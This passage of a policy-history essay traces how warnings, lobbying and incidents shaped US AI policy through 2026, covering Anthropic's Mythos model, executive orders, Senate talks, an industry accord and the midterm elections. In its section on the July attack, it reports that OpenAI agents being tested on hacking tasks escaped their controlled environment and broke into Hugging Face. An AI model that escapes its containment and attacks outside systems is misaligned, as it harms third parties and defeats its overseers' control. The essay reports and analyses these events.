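Vance's changes of tone allow a comparison of how one person responded to warnings and to an event. He gave his dismissive speech in Paris nearly two years after the extinction statement. In May 2025 he told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by a former OpenAI researcher and others in which humans lose control of AI, but no visible policy followed.

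Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and restricted access to it because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. *Anthropic’s Mythos throws White House AI strategy into ‘chaos’* (Gokmen, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that a White House briefing heightened Vance's concern. On a call with the heads of the leading companies, he warned that such models could enable cyberattacks that local governments were unprepared to resist. The administration, which had talked mostly about beating China, began to consider formal oversight of the most advanced models.

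Famous names were involved in the Mythos case too, because Anthropic had issued a warning along with the model. Amodei met Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, that month, and Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that they discussed Mythos. But officials could check what he told them, and they wanted federal agencies to use Mythos to look for flaws in their own networks. Officials who can watch a model break into their own department's computers don't need to estimate how often AI executives raise false alarms.

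Members of Congress were talking about Mythos as well. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, describes a roundtable that a House subcommittee held on 16 April. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the experts whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded the think tank that employed Omaar, said he didn't think AI would kill us, but he wanted the government to pay for serious safety research. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, spoke about AI in the war with Iran, AI's energy use and the climate. By September she was an original sponsor of the ban on superintelligence. Her public priorities had changed over the summer, though she might already have feared superintelligence privately in April.

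The White House planned to sign an order on 21 May setting up a process for reviewing new models before release. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) call the order so deferential to the industry that it disclaimed any power to compel companies. The White House still cancelled the signing ceremony about three hours before it was due. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that Sacks, who had by then left the White House, and other technology leaders had phoned the president.

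Trump signed a smaller version on 2 June. It asks companies to give the government 30 days to examine their most advanced models, and it rules out mandatory licensing. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks obtained the short review period and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it mandatory.

This is the clearest case since 2014 of personal contact changing a decision about AI, and the caller wanted less regulation. Sacks is not famous outside technology and politics, but he had worked for Trump, who trusted him, and he could reach him by phone on the morning when it mattered. Trump was also inclined to agree, since Axios adds that he was not keen on the first version himself. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, had similar success. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, note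 that he had built a close relationship with Trump and lobbied for months before the administration agreed, in December 2025, to let Nvidia sell powerful chips to approved Chinese customers.

The government nevertheless restrained Mythos more firmly than the order suggests. Officials had asked Anthropic to hold back wider access, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, did not allow its release to more companies and agencies until late June. *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* (Zimmermann, 2026) quotes him as having decided that "appropriate safeguards are in place". The model's ability to hack banks and government agencies had led Washington to hold it up within weeks, which none of the open letters had ever done for any model.

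### The attack on Hugging Face and the warnings of September

In July, a large group of agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their controlled environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Several prominent warnings followed in September.

| Date in 2026 | Events and warnings | Official responses |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | |
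| 23 July | | House members introduce the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act |
| Early September | An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigns with a warning | Senators are already negotiating a safety bill |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes an essay calling for a slower pace | |
| 14 September | | Trump calls the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" |
| 16 September | Hinton briefs senators | |
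| 23 September | Altman and Amodei address the UN Security Council | Sanders introduces his ban |
| 29 September | | Senate talks stall, and Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord |

The two House bills came less than two weeks after the attack and seven weeks before Amodei's essay, so the September warnings can't have caused them. Representative Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, said the incident had shown how fast an imagined risk can become real, according to Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time*.

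The attack probably affected the date of the Frontier Act more than its contents. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, license independent assessors, and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development work over an "imminent catastrophic risk". Congressional staff could hardly have designed all that in ten days. Such a bill takes months of work with experts, and AI-risk groups may have had more influence through that work than through any public letter.

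Coxon's resignation is the strongest candidate for a warning that made a difference on its own. He wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Gold (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that this "jolted awake" some lawmakers. Probably very few people in Washington knew his name. But he had seen the work from inside, and he gave up a job at one of the world's richest AI companies, which made it less likely that he was insincere. He also spoke when the attack was fresh in people's minds, and an equally alarming resignation in 2024 might have attracted little notice.

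He did not start the Senate negotiations, however. Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader John Thune were revising a bill that Thune and Klobuchar had first introduced in 2023. By 11 September they were discussing whether to require developers to prevent catastrophes and let the government block unsafe models, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Reuters attributed the pressure on the senators to the agents' attacks and to warnings from researchers who had left the companies.

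The day after that report, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on how fast to advance, and international cooperation. Altman, Hassabis and Musk agreed that the pace should slow. The four had competed bitterly for years, so their agreement should have impressed anyone who had assumed each was promoting his own product.

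Trump read the executives' appeals differently, asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy. People are normally more believable when they request something that could hurt them, but Trump seems to have taken the request as a reason to doubt that the executives understood their own interests or were telling the truth. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that AI-related stocks fell around the world after the appeals. That suggests investors expected a slowdown to cost some companies money, but the losers could have been chip makers and smaller rivals rather than the companies whose leaders had spoken.

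Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency, was more suspicious. He warned against letting companies use safety to lobby for rules that would act as a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). His agency had opened an investigation into several AI companies. Baker Botts links the pressure for enforcement to the summer's attacks, although Axios reported in September that the investigation had begun before OpenAI admitted its part in them.

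Advocates of regulation distrusted the companies too. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition that included FLI and CAIS's lobbying arm wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding standards set by the government rather than the companies. FLI and CAIS had organised the pause letter and the extinction statement, which depended on famous signatories. The new letter based its argument on the summer's "multi-agent AI incidents and multiple whistleblower accounts", which suggests that the groups that had relied most on famous names now thought this evidence would be more persuasive.

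### Hinton in the Senate and Altman at the United Nations

Hinton, Tegmark and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack, briefed senators privately on the same day. Hinton told them they had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act. Although he is a Nobel laureate, he based his case on what the agents had done, and NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) reports that he called the attack a "little Chernobyl".

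Sanders convened the meeting and invited no one from the companies. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this with Schumer's forums, where executives said what rules they could accept. It describes the three speakers as having no direct stake in how Congress writes the rules. As far as anyone knows, they have no financial stake, but Tegmark's institute signed the coalition's letter the same day.

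Sanders and Casar had announced the ban on 3 September, before the briefing, so the briefing can't have caused it. It better fits Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying, since a senator who had already made up his mind used a laureate to attract colleagues to the briefing and reporters to wait outside. It is unknown whether any of those colleagues changed their minds. They could also do little at once, because the House was about to leave for the election campaign and its speaker, Mike Johnson, had said that legislation couldn't be rushed.

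A week later, Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council and urged the United Nations to act. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) covers both their appeal and the launch of the bill that same Wednesday. Few audiences are more prestigious than the Security Council, but the United States can veto its resolutions, and Trump had already given his opinion. An appeal there could embarrass him or win over other governments, but it couldn't bind the United States, where most of the companies work.

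*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the Senate talks were at a standstill. Cruz, a decade after his first hearing on AI, said he was frustrated that the two parties still had no agreed bill. The talks had been gaining momentum before the month's most famous warnings and stopped after them. The warnings are unlikely to have caused the standstill, since the two sides had real disagreements and very little time, but they were not enough to produce an agreed bill.

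### The accord

That same day Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company will monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee review the audits. The one-page document gives the government no power to punish a company that breaks these commitments. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

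The accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay, and its outside auditors resemble the evaluators he had proposed. This is the strongest evidence that the September warnings influenced the White House. But the part of Amodei's advice that Trump accepted required nothing of the government, and it committed Anthropic and OpenAI to little that was new because they had already promised to admit evaluators. The accord contains nothing about a slower pace, which was the essay's main point.

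Other causes would also explain the accord. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reports that senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails, so the work started well before the essay. An election was five weeks away, and in a poll that month, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. A signing ceremony with six executives let the president show concern without accepting a law.

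The government has since made the promises a little firmer. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these dates. The accord will have had a result if the auditors publish what they find and a company delays a model because of it, but it will have been mainly ceremonial if a company misses the dates and the White House does nothing.

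### After the election

The Democrats won both houses in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined the two subjects, so the poll can't separate voters who were thinking of loss of control from those who were thinking of their electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, much as Leicht had predicted that a roused public would campaign on data centres instead of extinction.

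More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to help Congress respond when AI systems malfunction. Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the Frontier Act, is rewriting it to require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors, and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Her rewrite addresses what AI-risk groups fear more directly than anything in Biden's order. It also follows a summer in which people saw AI agents escape, so Trahan had less need to rely on others' word about the danger.

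The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no agreement in early December on what a law should contain or whether it should override the states' rules. Nat Purser, who works for a group that supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that she was more hopeful than a year before because the public had become more engaged and several states had passed their own laws. She did not mention the laureates or the company heads.

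Trump suggested in September that he wouldn't sign a bill with new rules for AI. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted. The Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.
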